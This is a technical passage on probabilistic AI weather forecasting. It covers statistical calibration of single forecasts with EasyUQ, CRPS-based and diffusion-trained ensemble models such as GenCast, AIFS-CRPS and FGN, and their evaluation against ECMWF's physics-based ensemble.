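The Huge Ensembles results need no extrapolation, but they come from one design whose perturbations were tuned for it. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, describe calibrating such ensembles at long lead times as delicate. In their experiments with DLESyM, an AI model that tracks only nine variables, even large perturbations grew too slowly. They suggest that an operator may have to compensate by making the perturbations larger than the real uncertainty in the analysis. That could give the right spread at day ten but too much on the first day.

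Perturbed starts and different weights can also be combined in models other than SFNO. The US weather agency does this with a version of GraphCast in its AI ensemble, AIGEFS. The ensemble has 31 members, runs for 16 days, and takes its starting states from GEFS, the agency's physics-based ensemble. NOAA (2025) reports that the two ensembles perform comparably.

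## Probabilities fitted to a single forecast

The ensembles described so far all need many runs, but a forecaster could run the model once and estimate probabilities from how its past forecasts turned out. Suppose a model has forecast about 14 degrees for Vienna, ten days ahead, on 200 occasions, and the temperature reached 20 degrees on 10 of them. The next time the model forecasts 14 degrees, the forecaster can put the chance of 20 degrees or more at 5%. If these probabilities were as good as an ensemble's, a single AI forecast and an archive of old ones would be enough to replace the ensemble.

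### Distributions that rise with the forecast

Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022), in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, turned this idea into a method with no settings to tune. EasyUQ is a special case of isotonic distributional regression. "Isotonic" means order-preserving: a higher forecast may never lower the chance of exceeding any threshold. Among all sets of distributions that obey this rule, EasyUQ finds the one with the lowest average CRPS on the past data. The steps are:

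1. Collect past forecasts and outcomes for one place, variable and lead time, and sort the pairs by forecast.
2. Choose a threshold $t$. Mark each pair 1 if the outcome was at or below $t$, and 0 otherwise.
3. Turn the marks into chances that never rise as the forecast rises. Where a mark is higher than the one before it, replace both with their average, and keep pooling neighbours until the order holds.
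4. Repeat with every past outcome as the threshold. Together, the chances for one forecast value make up its distribution.
5. For a new forecast that falls between two old ones, interpolate between their distributions.

For sorted forecasts $x_1 < \dots < x_n$ with outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the pooling has an exact formula:

$$\hat F_j(t) = \min_{k \le j}\; \max_{l \ge j}\; \frac{1}{l-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{l} \mathbb{1}\{y_i \le t\}$$

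Here $\hat F_j(t)$ is the fitted chance of an outcome at or below $t$ when the forecast is $x_j$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is the mark from step 2. The table shows the calculation for six invented pairs of temperatures, with the marks for a threshold of 6 degrees.

| Forecast | Outcome | Mark for 6 degrees | Fitted chance of 6 or below | Full fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 for certain |
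| 4 | 7 | 0 | 2/3 | 5 (1/2), 6 (1/6), 7 (1/3) |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 2/3 | 5 (1/2), 6 (1/6), 7 (1/3) |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 2/3 | 6 (2/3), 7 (1/3) |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 9 (1/2), 12 (1/2) |
| 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 (1/2), 12 (1/2) |

The marks for forecasts of 4 and 6 degrees are in the wrong order, so both are replaced by their average, 1/2. The mark for a forecast of 8 degrees is 1, which is higher than 1/2, so all three are replaced by their average, 2/3. A new forecast of 7 degrees lies halfway between 6 and 8, and the fitted chances for the actual temperature are 25% for 5 degrees, 42% for 6 and 33% for 7.

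The six unadjusted forecasts have an average CRPS of 2.0, and the fitted distributions have 0.44. Much of that improvement comes from scoring the fit on the same outcomes used to make it. For example, the fit assigns a 100% probability to 3 degrees when the forecast is 2 degrees. Fits used in practice need far more data. Walz and colleagues used 5,114 pairs of forecasts and outcomes at each grid point.

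The method uses only the rank order of the forecasts, so shrinking all of a model's departures from a fixed average to a quarter of their size does not change the fitted probabilities. The same shrinking cut the RMSE in the earlier day-ten example.

### Scores against a real ensemble

Walz and colleagues fitted EasyUQ to ECMWF's high-resolution run, HRES, using data from 2010 to 2016, and tested it on data from 2017 and 2018. Bülte and colleagues fitted it to Pangu-Weather over Europe using data from 2018 to 2021, and tested it on data from 2022. The table gives the CRPS for temperature at 850 hPa, in degrees.

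| Single forecast | Lead time | Fitted probabilities | ECMWF ensemble | Fitted score worse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 3 days | 0.74 | 0.70 | 6% |
| HRES | 5 days | 1.12 | 1.00 | 12% |
| Pangu-Weather | 6 hours to 2 days | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Pangu-Weather | 2 to 5 days | 0.82 | 0.75 | 9% |
| Pangu-Weather | 5 to 7.75 days | 1.55 | 1.33 | 17% |

This is a good result for one run, although the gap widens with lead time. For temperature at 2 metres, the fit to Pangu-Weather was better than the ensemble up to day five and worse afterwards. The ensemble was at a disadvantage because the fit removes local biases, while the ensemble's biases had not been corrected. Bülte and colleagues also tried a small neural network that took several Pangu-Weather variables as input, but it improved on EasyUQ only slightly.

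Gneiting and colleagues extended the comparison to day ten using the potential CRPS. They calculated it by fitting EasyUQ to the same forecasts they were evaluating and averaging the CRPS of the result, which gives the best score any order-preserving fit could have achieved. They used global 2020 forecasts of sea-level pressure, 2-metre temperature and 10-metre wind, with 732 start times at each of 29,040 grid points.

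The potential CRPS of HRES was nearly equal to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble. This is more impressive than their correlation across grid points, which was close to 1 partly because both scores are larger where the weather varies more. The single run looked somewhat better than the ensemble at day one but worse at days seven and ten, even though its probabilities were fitted to the outcomes used to score them. By day seven, the ensemble evidently contains information that a single run lacks.

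GraphCast had a lower potential CRPS than HRES for all three variables at every lead time from one to ten days, when both started from ECMWF's analysis. In the lagged ensembles of Brenowitz and colleagues, by contrast, GraphCast's advantage had almost vanished. The theory of squared error suggests why. Let $r$ again be the correlation between the conditional mean and the outcome. One realistic run then has a correlation of only $r^2$ with the outcome, and if all the distributions are bell curves, perfectly fitted probabilities have a CRPS larger than an ideal ensemble's by the factor

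$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r^4}{1-r^2}} = \sqrt{1+r^2}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the fit is 12% worse than the ensemble. It would match the ensemble if the single forecast were the conditional mean and the uncertainty were the same every day. Training on squared error moves a network towards the conditional mean. This averaging makes an AI map misleading to look at, but it also makes the forecast a better basis for fitted probabilities. A lagged ensemble gives the physics-based model the same benefit.

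### Extremes and new records

An average score is dominated by ordinary days. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, kept the EasyUQ step and changed the score. The CRPS adds up squared errors in probability over all thresholds, and their version counts only thresholds above a chosen value $t$:

$$S_t = \int_{t}^{\infty} \bigl[\,p(u) - H(u - y)\,\bigr]^2 \, du$$

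Here $p(u)$ is the forecast chance of an outcome at or below $u$, $y$ is the actual outcome, and $H$ is 1 when $u$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Biegert and colleagues average this score over all days, including those without an extreme, so false alarms worsen a model's score. They compared HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on 702 start times in 2020, using thresholds from 1979 to 2019 ERA5 data. The ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose. For events beyond the 99th percentile, FuXi did best in 28% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable and lead time.

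Zhongwei Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had concluded that physics-based models forecast records better. Biegert and colleagues think both results can hold. An AI model may miss a record of 38 degrees by forecasting 34. But if extreme heat usually follows its forecasts of 34, a forecaster who knows this can still issue a warning. EasyUQ measures that information and leaves out the systematic error.

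For record-breaking weather, however, the potential score measures skill that nobody could have used in advance. EasyUQ gives probability only to outcomes in its archive, so in real use it puts the chance of a new record at zero whichever model it starts from, and every model gets the same score. Biegert and colleagues also fitted EasyUQ to Pangu-Weather and HRES on 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking stayed largely the same at the 99th percentile, but the gap between real and potential scores generally widened as the thresholds became more extreme.

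### Jewson's comparison of mean and spread

Fitted probabilities leave out the ensemble's estimate of how uncertain today's weather is. An old result suggests that this loss is small. Jewson (2003), in *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation as inputs*, used ECMWF's 51-member forecasts of daily mean temperature at London's Heathrow airport for 2002. The full statistical model was

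$$T_i \sim N(\alpha + \beta m_i,\; \gamma + \delta s_i)$$

where $T_i$ is the temperature on day $i$, $m_i$ the ensemble mean and $s_i$ the spread, and the second entry is the standard deviation. Jewson also fitted versions that replaced the mean with a single member, or dropped the spread and assumed the same uncertainty every day. The measure of success was the log-likelihood, which is higher when a forecast gives more probability to what happened.

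Using the ensemble mean instead of one member raised the log-likelihood by 10 to 70, and adding the spread raised it by 0 to 10. The gain from the mean was about 4 times the gain from the spread at short lead times, 10 to 20 times at medium ones and roughly 100 times at the longest. The last ratio is imprecise because the gain from the spread was very small and noisy at those lead times.

Jewson explained the result in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature* (2004) by noting that expected temperature changes a great deal from day to day, while its uncertainty changes little. For the same station, *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration of Medium Range Ensemble* put the predictable variations in uncertainty at only 5% to 20% of the average uncertainty.

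Jewson used one year of data from one station and scored the models on the same days used to fit them. On new days, the spread brought no detectable benefit. Wilks and Hamill (2007), in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, later tested the effect of a longer record, using 26 years of forecasts from one fixed American model at 19 stations, for 1 to 14 days ahead. With one year of training data, formulas that used the spread overfitted and simpler ones did better, but with 25 years the formulas with spread did better for daily temperature. They note, however, that Hamill, Whitaker and Wei (2004), in *Ensemble reforecasting*, had gained nothing from adding the spread for precipitation averaged over days 6 to 10 and 8 to 14.

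The ensemble spread probably improves the average score of a temperature forecast only slightly. Jewson's result does not support using a single run, because the useful mean came from 51 runs. It supports using a single AI forecast only to the extent that the network has learned to approximate that mean.

### The same uncertainty on calm and stormy days

Small variations in uncertainty can greatly change the probability of rare events. If the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.8 on half of all days and 1.2 on the other half, a variation of 20% and so the top of the 5% to 20% range, a forecaster who always assumes 1.0 has an average CRPS only about 1% worse than one who knows which kind of day it is. But the chance of an outcome 3 units above the forecast is 0.62% on the more uncertain days and 0.009% on the others, a factor of 70, while the forecaster who assumes 1.0 gives 0.13%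 on both. Jewson allowed that the spread might be more useful for such tails.

EasyUQ lets the uncertainty vary, but only with the forecast value. If the model forecasts 14 degrees under a settled high and again ahead of a deepening low, both days get the same distribution, although errors grow faster near the low. Fitted probabilities can therefore be reliable over a year and still be too confident on stormy days. Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* describes a stricter test of reliability that checks groups of forecasts separately, such as those with large and small spread.

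### Rain over a river basin

EasyUQ fits each place, lead time and variable separately, so it cannot give the chance of things happening together. Imagine two catchments that drain past the same town. For day ten, the fits give each a 20% chance of 50 mm of rain and otherwise no rain. The town floods only if both catchments get the rain. The fitted probabilities are compatible with very different risks:

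| Weather on the day | Chance of rain in both catchments |
|---|---|
| A front wide enough to cover both or miss both | 20% |
| Unrelated thunderstorms | 4% |
| A narrow storm that can hit only one | 0% |

With an ensemble, a hydrologist adds up the rain in each member and counts the members that flood the town. The same problem affects the uncertainty of any basin total. If $R_i$ is the rain in part $i$ of the basin, then

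$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i R_i\Big) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(R_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

and separate fits supply only the first sum. For ten parts that each have a standard deviation of 15 mm, the total has a standard deviation of 47 mm if the parts are independent and 120 mm if every pair has a correlation of 0.6. Someone who combined the fits as if they were independent would understate the uncertainty by a factor of 2.5. Totals over several days raise the same difficulty, as do floods that depend on both rain and melting snow.

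Forecasters can partly restore the links between places. In the Schaake shuffle, they draw, say, 50 values from the fitted distribution at each place and pick 50 past dates. The largest value at each place goes to the date when that place was wettest, the next largest to the second wettest date, and so on. Each date then becomes a scenario with a realistic pattern of rain, but the pattern comes from past weather and may not suit today's weather. Ensemble copula coupling instead takes the ranking from the members of a physics-based ensemble, so it needs the many runs that the fit was meant to avoid. AI models trained to produce ensembles learn such joint patterns directly.

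### Correcting an ensemble's own errors

Statistical fitting also works on ensembles. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, corrected 10-metre wind forecasts from IFS ENS and AIFS ENS at 9,246 weather stations. For each station and lead time they fitted a bell curve cut off at zero, with

$$\mu = a + b^2 \bar f, \qquad \sigma^2 = c^2 + d^2 S^2$$

where $\bar f$ and $S^2$ are the ensemble's mean and variance, and $a$ to $d$ come from the previous 60 days. They tested the forecasts on 79 days from September to November 2025, up to 15 days ahead.

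Both uncorrected ensembles had far too little spread, especially at short lead times, and scored worse than a forecast made from the station's last 50 observed wind speeds. Part of the mismatch probably comes from comparing the wind at a model's grid point with a ten-minute average at one spot. After correction, both ensembles scored better than the recent observations up to day 11.

Without correction, the CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse than that of IFS ENS at every lead time. The correction removed most of the difference, and IFS ENS remained significantly better only on days 1 to 4 and on day 15. The test covers one variable over a few months, and ECMWF has since replaced both versions. Still, a comparison between a fitted single forecast and an ensemble should correct the ensemble too. Walz and colleagues cite a test for rain at Frankfurt airport in which isotonic regression on the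 full ECMWF ensemble beat both the uncorrected ensemble and EasyUQ on the single run.

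## AI models trained to produce ensembles

Probabilities fitted to a single forecast leave out how the weather in different places is related and most of the day-to-day change in uncertainty. A network can learn both if its developers train it to produce samples of the possible weather instead of one best value. The network takes random noise as an extra input, so 50 runs from the same analysis with different noise give 50 different forecasts, each of which should look realistic.

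Developers train these networks in two ways. Google DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. ECMWF trained AIFS-CRPS, the research model behind AIFS ENS, to minimize the CRPS of a small group of members scored together.

### How diffusion produces a forecast

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes the published version of GenCast, which advances 12 hours at a time on a 0.25-degree grid, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 steps. At each step the network receives the two most recent states and produces $Z$, the change from the latest state to the next, rescaled so that every variable has the same variance.

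For training, the team took real 12-hour changes from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2018, added random noise $\varepsilon$ of strength $\sigma$, and had the network recover the original. The network, called a denoiser and written $D$, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(\sigma)\left(D(Z+\varepsilon;\, X^{t-1}, X^{t-2}, \sigma) - Z\right)^2\right]$$

where $X^{t-1}$ and $X^{t-2}$ are the two earlier states and $\lambda(\sigma)$ is a weight for each noise strength. The strengths range from faint to so strong that almost nothing of the original remains.

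A forecast starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. In the simplest version, a step from noise strength $\sigma_i$ to a lower strength $\sigma_{i+1}$ is

$$z_{i+1} = D(z_i) + \frac{\sigma_{i+1}}{\sigma_i}\left(z_i - D(z_i)\right)$$

The step moves the noisy state $z_i$ part of the way towards the denoiser's estimate and leaves some of the noise for later steps. GenCast takes 20 steps of a more accurate kind. Each step except the last uses the denoiser twice, so one 12-hour forecast needs 39 passes through the network. GenCast then adds the denoised change to the latest weather state and begins the next 12 hours with new noise.

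Training with squared error makes deterministic forecasts smooth, but a diffusion model trained with it can still produce sharp ones. Its denoiser also returns a conditional mean, but one that depends on the noisy state as well. At first that state contains little information, so the estimate is a blurred average. As the noise falls, the state increasingly narrows the possibilities to one outcome, and the average of what is still possible becomes sharp.

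Suppose a value will be either +1 or −1 with equal probability, for example because a front either passes or stalls. A deterministic network trained on squared error returns 0, a value that cannot occur. A perfect denoiser returns $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities given the noisy value $z$. This table shows a forecast that starts at 1.5 and takes only three denoising steps.

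| Noise strength | Current value | Denoiser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.98 | |

A forecast that starts at −1.5 ends at −0.98. Half of the starting values lead to each outcome, as they should.

To find out how much diffusion contributes, Price and colleagues also trained a deterministic model with the same architecture and 12-hour step, and made an ensemble from it by perturbing the analysis. This ensemble matched or beat IFS ENS on 82% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time tested. But it was consistently under-dispersive, and GenCast had a better CRPS than this ensemble on 99% of the combinations. This is direct evidence that the training method causes part of the missing spread.

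### Why the CRPS rewards spread

Training on the CRPS produces a member in a single pass per step. The usual objective is the fair CRPS, which for $M$ members and an outcome $y$ is

$$\mathrm{fCRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lvert x_j - y\rvert - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\lvert x_j - x_k\rvert$$

The first term pulls the members towards the outcome, and the second pushes them away from each other. Assume that the outcome and the members follow bell curves with the same centre and with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $s$. The average squared error of a member is $\sigma^2 + s^2$, which is lowest when all members are identical. The average fair CRPS is

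$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2} - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

which is lowest when $s = \sigma$. The earlier day-ten example had an uncertainty of 87 m in the height of the 500 hPa surface. With that value, the two scores are:

| Spread of the members | RMSE of one member | Average fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 87 m | 69.1 m |
| 43 m | 97 m | 52.8 m |
| 69 m | 111 m | 49.4 m |
| 87 m | 122 m | 48.9 m |
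| 173 m | 194 m | 56.8 m |

Near its minimum, the CRPS changes little with ensemble spread. A spread 20% too small worsens the score by only about 1%, so a network can score well with an ensemble that is noticeably under-dispersive. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026), which introduces the ATLAS model, describes how the part of the score that encourages spread gives a weaker signal than the part that penalises error, and training settles on too little spread.

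The correction for ensemble size is important in training because memory limits developers to a few members. In the bell-curve example, a model trained with two members on the ordinary CRPS would learn a spread only 38% as large as it should be. The average of the fair CRPS does not depend on the number of members, so two are enough.

The fair version has a flaw of its own. For two members it reduces to

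$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lvert x_1-y\rvert + \lvert x_2-y\rvert - \lvert x_1-x_2\rvert\right)$$

If $x_1$ equals the outcome, the score is zero wherever $x_2$ lies, even if it is a thousand degrees away. With any number of members, the same happens when all but one match the outcome exactly. The low-precision arithmetic used in training makes such matches more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore introduced the almost fair CRPS, a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS:

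$$\mathrm{afCRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\lvert x_j - y\rvert - \frac{1-\epsilon}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}\lvert x_j - x_k\rvert, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{0.05}{M}$$

When the first member is exactly right, a second member that is 10 degrees off now adds a penalty of 0.125 degrees. The change also biases the ensemble slightly towards too little spread, by about 5% with two members and 2.5% with four in the bell-curve example.

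### Training AIFS-CRPS

The network is similar to that of the deterministic AIFS. It draws independent noise at every point of its internal grid, passes it through a small additional network, and uses the result to rescale the signals in its main layers. During training, all the members start from the same ERA5 state, so only the noise separates them. Lang and colleagues trained a version with a grid of about 1 degree on four members and a version with a 0.25-degree grid on two, to limit the cost. The training had four stages:

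1. The network forecast a single 6-hour step, for 300,000 updates of its weights.
2. It forecast two steps in a row, for 60,000 updates.
3. The chains grew from 3 steps to 12, or from 18 hours to 72, over about 45,000 updates.
4. The team fine-tuned the network on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2023, again with chains of up to 72 hours.

The first three stages used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017.

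At each step, AIFS-CRPS calculates a change and adds it to the previous state. To move a front, the change must exactly erase it from its old position, and small errors leave remnants that build up over many steps. In early versions, contour lines of 500 hPa height became wiggly by hour 300. Lang and colleagues mostly fixed the problem by smoothing the previous state to about 2.5 degrees before adding the change, which makes the network generate the fine detail anew at each step.

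### Fine detail after 24 and 240 hours

In the wind maps by Lang and colleagues described earlier, the AIFS trained on squared error loses much of its fine detail between 24 and 240 hours. Members of AIFS-CRPS are not visibly blurred at 240 hours on either grid.

The maps come from one date, but spectra averaged over 12 start dates agree with them. Small-scale variations of temperature at 850 hPa lost energy steadily with lead time in the AIFS trained on squared error, but not in AIFS-CRPS. Both models were trained on chains of up to 72 hours, so training on long chains does not by itself cause smoothing. Long chains reward forecasting the average of possible outcomes only when the model is trained on squared error rather than the CRPS.

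Smoothing also distorts quantities that forecasters calculate from the maps. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 metres per second from the west or the east, depending on where a low passes, the average wind is zero, although a gale is certain. *GenCast*, the 2023 preprint, reports that GraphCast's wind speeds had a large negative bias for this reason, while GenCast's had almost none.

Sharp ensemble members can build up too much small-scale energy rather than lose it, as Chen and colleagues found in AIFS ENS and GenCast. AIFS-CRPS also gains a little too much small-scale variation in 500 hPa height. *FourCastNet 3* reports that NVIDIA's model of the same name stays within about 20% of ERA5's power at every scale after 15 days. Its developers credit its design and a training objective that scores the waves making up each map as well as the individual points.

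### Scores against IFS ENS

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) reported the first of these results. Its ensemble model, NeuralGCM-ENS, was trained on two members at a time and on forecasts of up to five days. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced FGN, a Google DeepMind model trained to minimize CRPS instead of using diffusion. Its 56 members come from four separately trained networks. The table gives each model's CRPS relative to IFS ENS.

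| Model | Published | Weather tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-ENS | November 2023 | 2020 | Better for almost all variables and lead times from 1 to 15 days |
| GenCast | December 2024 | 2019 | Significantly better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations |
| AIFS-CRPS | December 2024 | February to September 2024 | Better for most variables, often by 5% to 20%; worse at 100 hPa and above |
| FGN | June 2025 | 2023 | Better on 99.3% of combinations, by 10.8% on average |
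| FourCastNet 3 | July 2025 | 2020 | Better, and almost level with GenCast |

The tests on 2019 and 2020 used IFS ENS forecasts from before its June 2023 upgrade to a finer grid. Alet and colleagues compared the parts of 2023 before and after the upgrade. The version of GenCast that Google runs on operational analyses beat IFS ENS by an average of 5.6% before the upgrade and 3.7% after it, while FGN's advantage fell from 12.0% to 9.7%. The two periods cover different seasons, so the upgrade may not explain the whole change. The AI models had another advantage in the older tests because each system was scored against its own analysis, ERA5 for the AI models and the operational one for IFS ENS. AIFS-CRPS had no such advantage, since it started from the same states as IFS ENS and was scored against the same analysis.

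Newer models have surpassed most of these results. FGN beat GenCast on 99.9% of combinations in 2023, by 6.5% on average, and Google distributes its forecasts as WeatherNext 2. Google announced its successor on 3 September 2026 in *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). According to *WeatherNext 3*, the model sets the state of the art for medium-range skill, uses the latest satellite data and forecasts surface weather hourly on a 0.1-degree grid.

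Smaller projects have also caught up. *U-Cast* (2026) reports a simple network that beats IFS ENS on 92.9% of combinations, by 5.0% on average. Astra, the model in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026), had a lower CRPS than IFS ENS on all 600 combinations tested for 2020, out to day 15, and beat GenCast on 513 of them.

### Days 10 to 15

GenCast's advantage over IFS ENS holds at long range, with a significantly better CRPS on 99.6% of combinations beyond 36 hours, but it is often largest in the first three to five days. FGN's advantage over GenCast also shrinks, from 10.4% for 10-metre wind speed at short lead times to 1% or 2% at long ones.

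The theory predicts this because the CRPS of an ideal ensemble is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation between the conditional mean and the outcome. If a better model raises $r$ by 10%, the CRPS falls by 3.6% when $r$ is 0.5 but by only 0.4% when $r$ is 0.2. By day 15, even a much better model can do little more than match a forecast based on the seasonal record.

Kochkov and colleagues found that beyond about seven days, the ensemble means of NeuralGCM-ENS and IFS ENS had considerably lower RMSE than any of the deterministic models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The deterministic models did worse even though they were trained on squared error, which should favour them on this measure.

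Rain is the clearest exception to the AI models' lead at long range. In the 0.25-degree test, AIFS-CRPS forecast 24-hour rainfall better than IFS ENS for about the first eight forecast days and worse after that. Lang and colleagues think the cause is probably too little spread. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes a coarse NeuralGCM trained on satellite measurements of rain. The model beat IFS ENS on rain for all 15 forecast days in its 2020 test but did worse on other variables. After day seven, though, its probabilities of heavy rain were less accurate than the long-run frequencies.

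The spread of the AI ensembles is usually close to right. FGN's ratio of spread to error stayed near 1 at all lead times. FourCastNet 3 had slightly too much spread on the first day and then too little, before gradually approaching the right level. GenCast's ratio was typically just below 1 in 2019, but *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* finds that GenCast often has too much spread at longer lead times.

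AIFS-CRPS had too much spread outside the tropics for several variables, most clearly for 500 hPa height. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the singular vectors in the starting states, which ECMWF adds to make the physics-based ensemble reliable. A related cause may be that errors in the analysis are counted twice. Because the network was trained from unperturbed ERA5 states, its noise had to account for errors in both the analysis and the model, and perturbing the starting states adds the analysis errors again. The published version of GenCast avoids this by starting every member from the same analysis, although the preprint version used perturbed ones. Chen and colleagues describe NeuralGCM-ENS as also starting every member from the same analysis.

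### Coherent maps from single-point scores

The CRPS compares members with the outcome for one variable at one place at a time. Shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at every grid point would therefore leave the CRPS unchanged, but the maps would be unrealistic. A single map might combine Vienna's weather from member 12 with Bratislava's from member 40. In the earlier example of two catchments under a wide front, shuffling would cut the forecast chance of rain in both from 20% to 4% without changing the CRPS at either.

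NeuralGCM-ENS and FourCastNet 3 encourage spatially coherent maps by adding the CRPS of the waves that make up each map to the training loss. FGN has no such term, yet its maps are coherent. Alet and colleagues attribute this to the way noise enters the network. For each 6-hour step, a member draws only 32 random numbers, which affect all of the forecast's roughly 87 million values through weights shared by all locations. The network therefore cannot vary the weather in Vienna independently of the weather in Bratislava. They argue that the easiest way for the network to get the uncertainty right everywhere with so few numbers is to learn how the weather in different places varies together.

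This is a plausible explanation but not a guarantee, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge. If a single random number $z$ sets the temperature in two towns, a network that warms both when $z$ is high has exactly the same single-point score as one that warms the first and cools the second. Using only a few random numbers rules out the shuffled ensemble but does not determine which pattern is right. That information has to come from the design of the network, which treats neighbouring places alike, and from the weather patterns in the two input states.

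The evidence for FGN is good. Alet and colleagues averaged forecasts over areas 120 to 3,828 km wide, a test on which a model would do badly if it misrepresented how weather in different places is related. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on these averages and by 7.5% on the highest value in each area. It also did better on the difference in height between the 300 and 500 hPa surfaces, although its training objective did not include that difference. A version no larger than GenCast, with a single network and no training on chains of forecasts, matched or beat GenCast on 91% of combinations, so training on long chains does not explain why FGN's maps are coherent.

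Some of the method's maps of humidity high in the atmosphere show a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh, possibly because 32 numbers tie neighbouring points together too tightly. The version without chain training produced unphysical states in roughly 0.1% of forecasts by day 15. One of the networks trained for the full model was also unstable, and the team had to replace it.

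### Tropical cyclones

Cyclones test whether good average scores extend to rare and dangerous weather. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, ran or collected 15-day ensembles for 178 storms of at least hurricane strength. They turned each ensemble's storm positions into a probability map and scored the probability it assigned to the storm's actual position. Averaging the members into one track would hide information. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the members of IFS ENS split into separate clusters, and an average track would have run between them.

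| Model | Years | Storms scored | Share on which it beat IFS ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021 to 2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021 to 2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

Alet and colleagues estimate that, at lead times of 3 to 5.5 days, FGN's average cyclone track is as accurate as GenCast's with one day less lead time. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) likewise reports that the company's cyclone forecasts give up to an extra day of warning.

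Forecasts of cyclone intensity are worse. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the bias of IFS ENS stayed below 10%. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and the AI models' winds remained close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on operational analyses. Chalumeau and colleagues also found errors in the ensemble spread. The models did capture how wind and pressure vary together, which supports the case that FGN learns realistic links between variables. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, against −0.88 in the operational analysis.

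The study selected storms that were already known to have formed, so it does not measure how often a model forecasts a cyclone that never forms. It also scores only ensemble members in which the tracking software found the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues cite a conflicting result from TCBench, a 2026 benchmark by Gomez and colleagues, in which the American physics-based ensemble GEFS beat the AI ensembles on track CRPS one to five days ahead. The two studies are hard to reconcile because they use different models, seasons and scoring rules.

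### Heat, cold and local weather

In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast forecast extreme heat, cold and wind better than IFS ENS at most lead times. For winds above the 99.99th percentile, its advantage was no longer significant beyond seven days.

The 2026 evidence favouring physics-based models comes largely from tests of deterministic AI models. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared AIFS Single, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's unperturbed run on dangerous weather from 2020 to 2024. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, AIFS Single forecast the highest temperature better than ECMWF's run at every lead time, but none of the AI models did so for the night-time minimum, which matters for deaths because people cannot cool down on hot nights. In severe freezes, the AI models forecast the lowest temperatures poorly at long lead times, possibly because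 of a warm bias or low predictability. The AI models also had larger errors than ECMWF's run in wind speed at cyclone landfall throughout the Eastern Hemisphere.

Such results do not necessarily apply to models trained to produce ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) finds that probabilistic AI models forecast record-breaking heat better than physics-based models do. Zhongwei Zhang, Fischer and colleagues had concluded the opposite about records.

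Physics-based models can still outperform AI models where local detail matters. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) compares AIFS-CRPS with MOGREPS-UK, the UK Met Office's regional ensemble, on 2-metre temperature at British sites. MOGREPS-UK was better at every lead time except day five. A blend of the two ensembles was better than either alone at all lead times.

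## Forecasting systems in daily operation

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on past weather. Weather centres now issue AI forecasts several times a day, and daily use reveals faults that these tests can miss. ECMWF has the fullest record, because it runs AIFS Single, AIFS ENS and the physics-based IFS ENS side by side.

### ECMWF's three systems

AIFS Single became operational on 25 February 2025 and AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025. ECMWF replaced both with version 2 on 12 May 2026. When it launched the ensemble, ECMWF (2025) described AIFS Single as accurate but said the full range of scenarios was worth much more to users.

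| System | Members | Grid | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ENS | 51 | 9 km | 15 days at 00 and 12 UTC, 6 days at 06 and 18 UTC |
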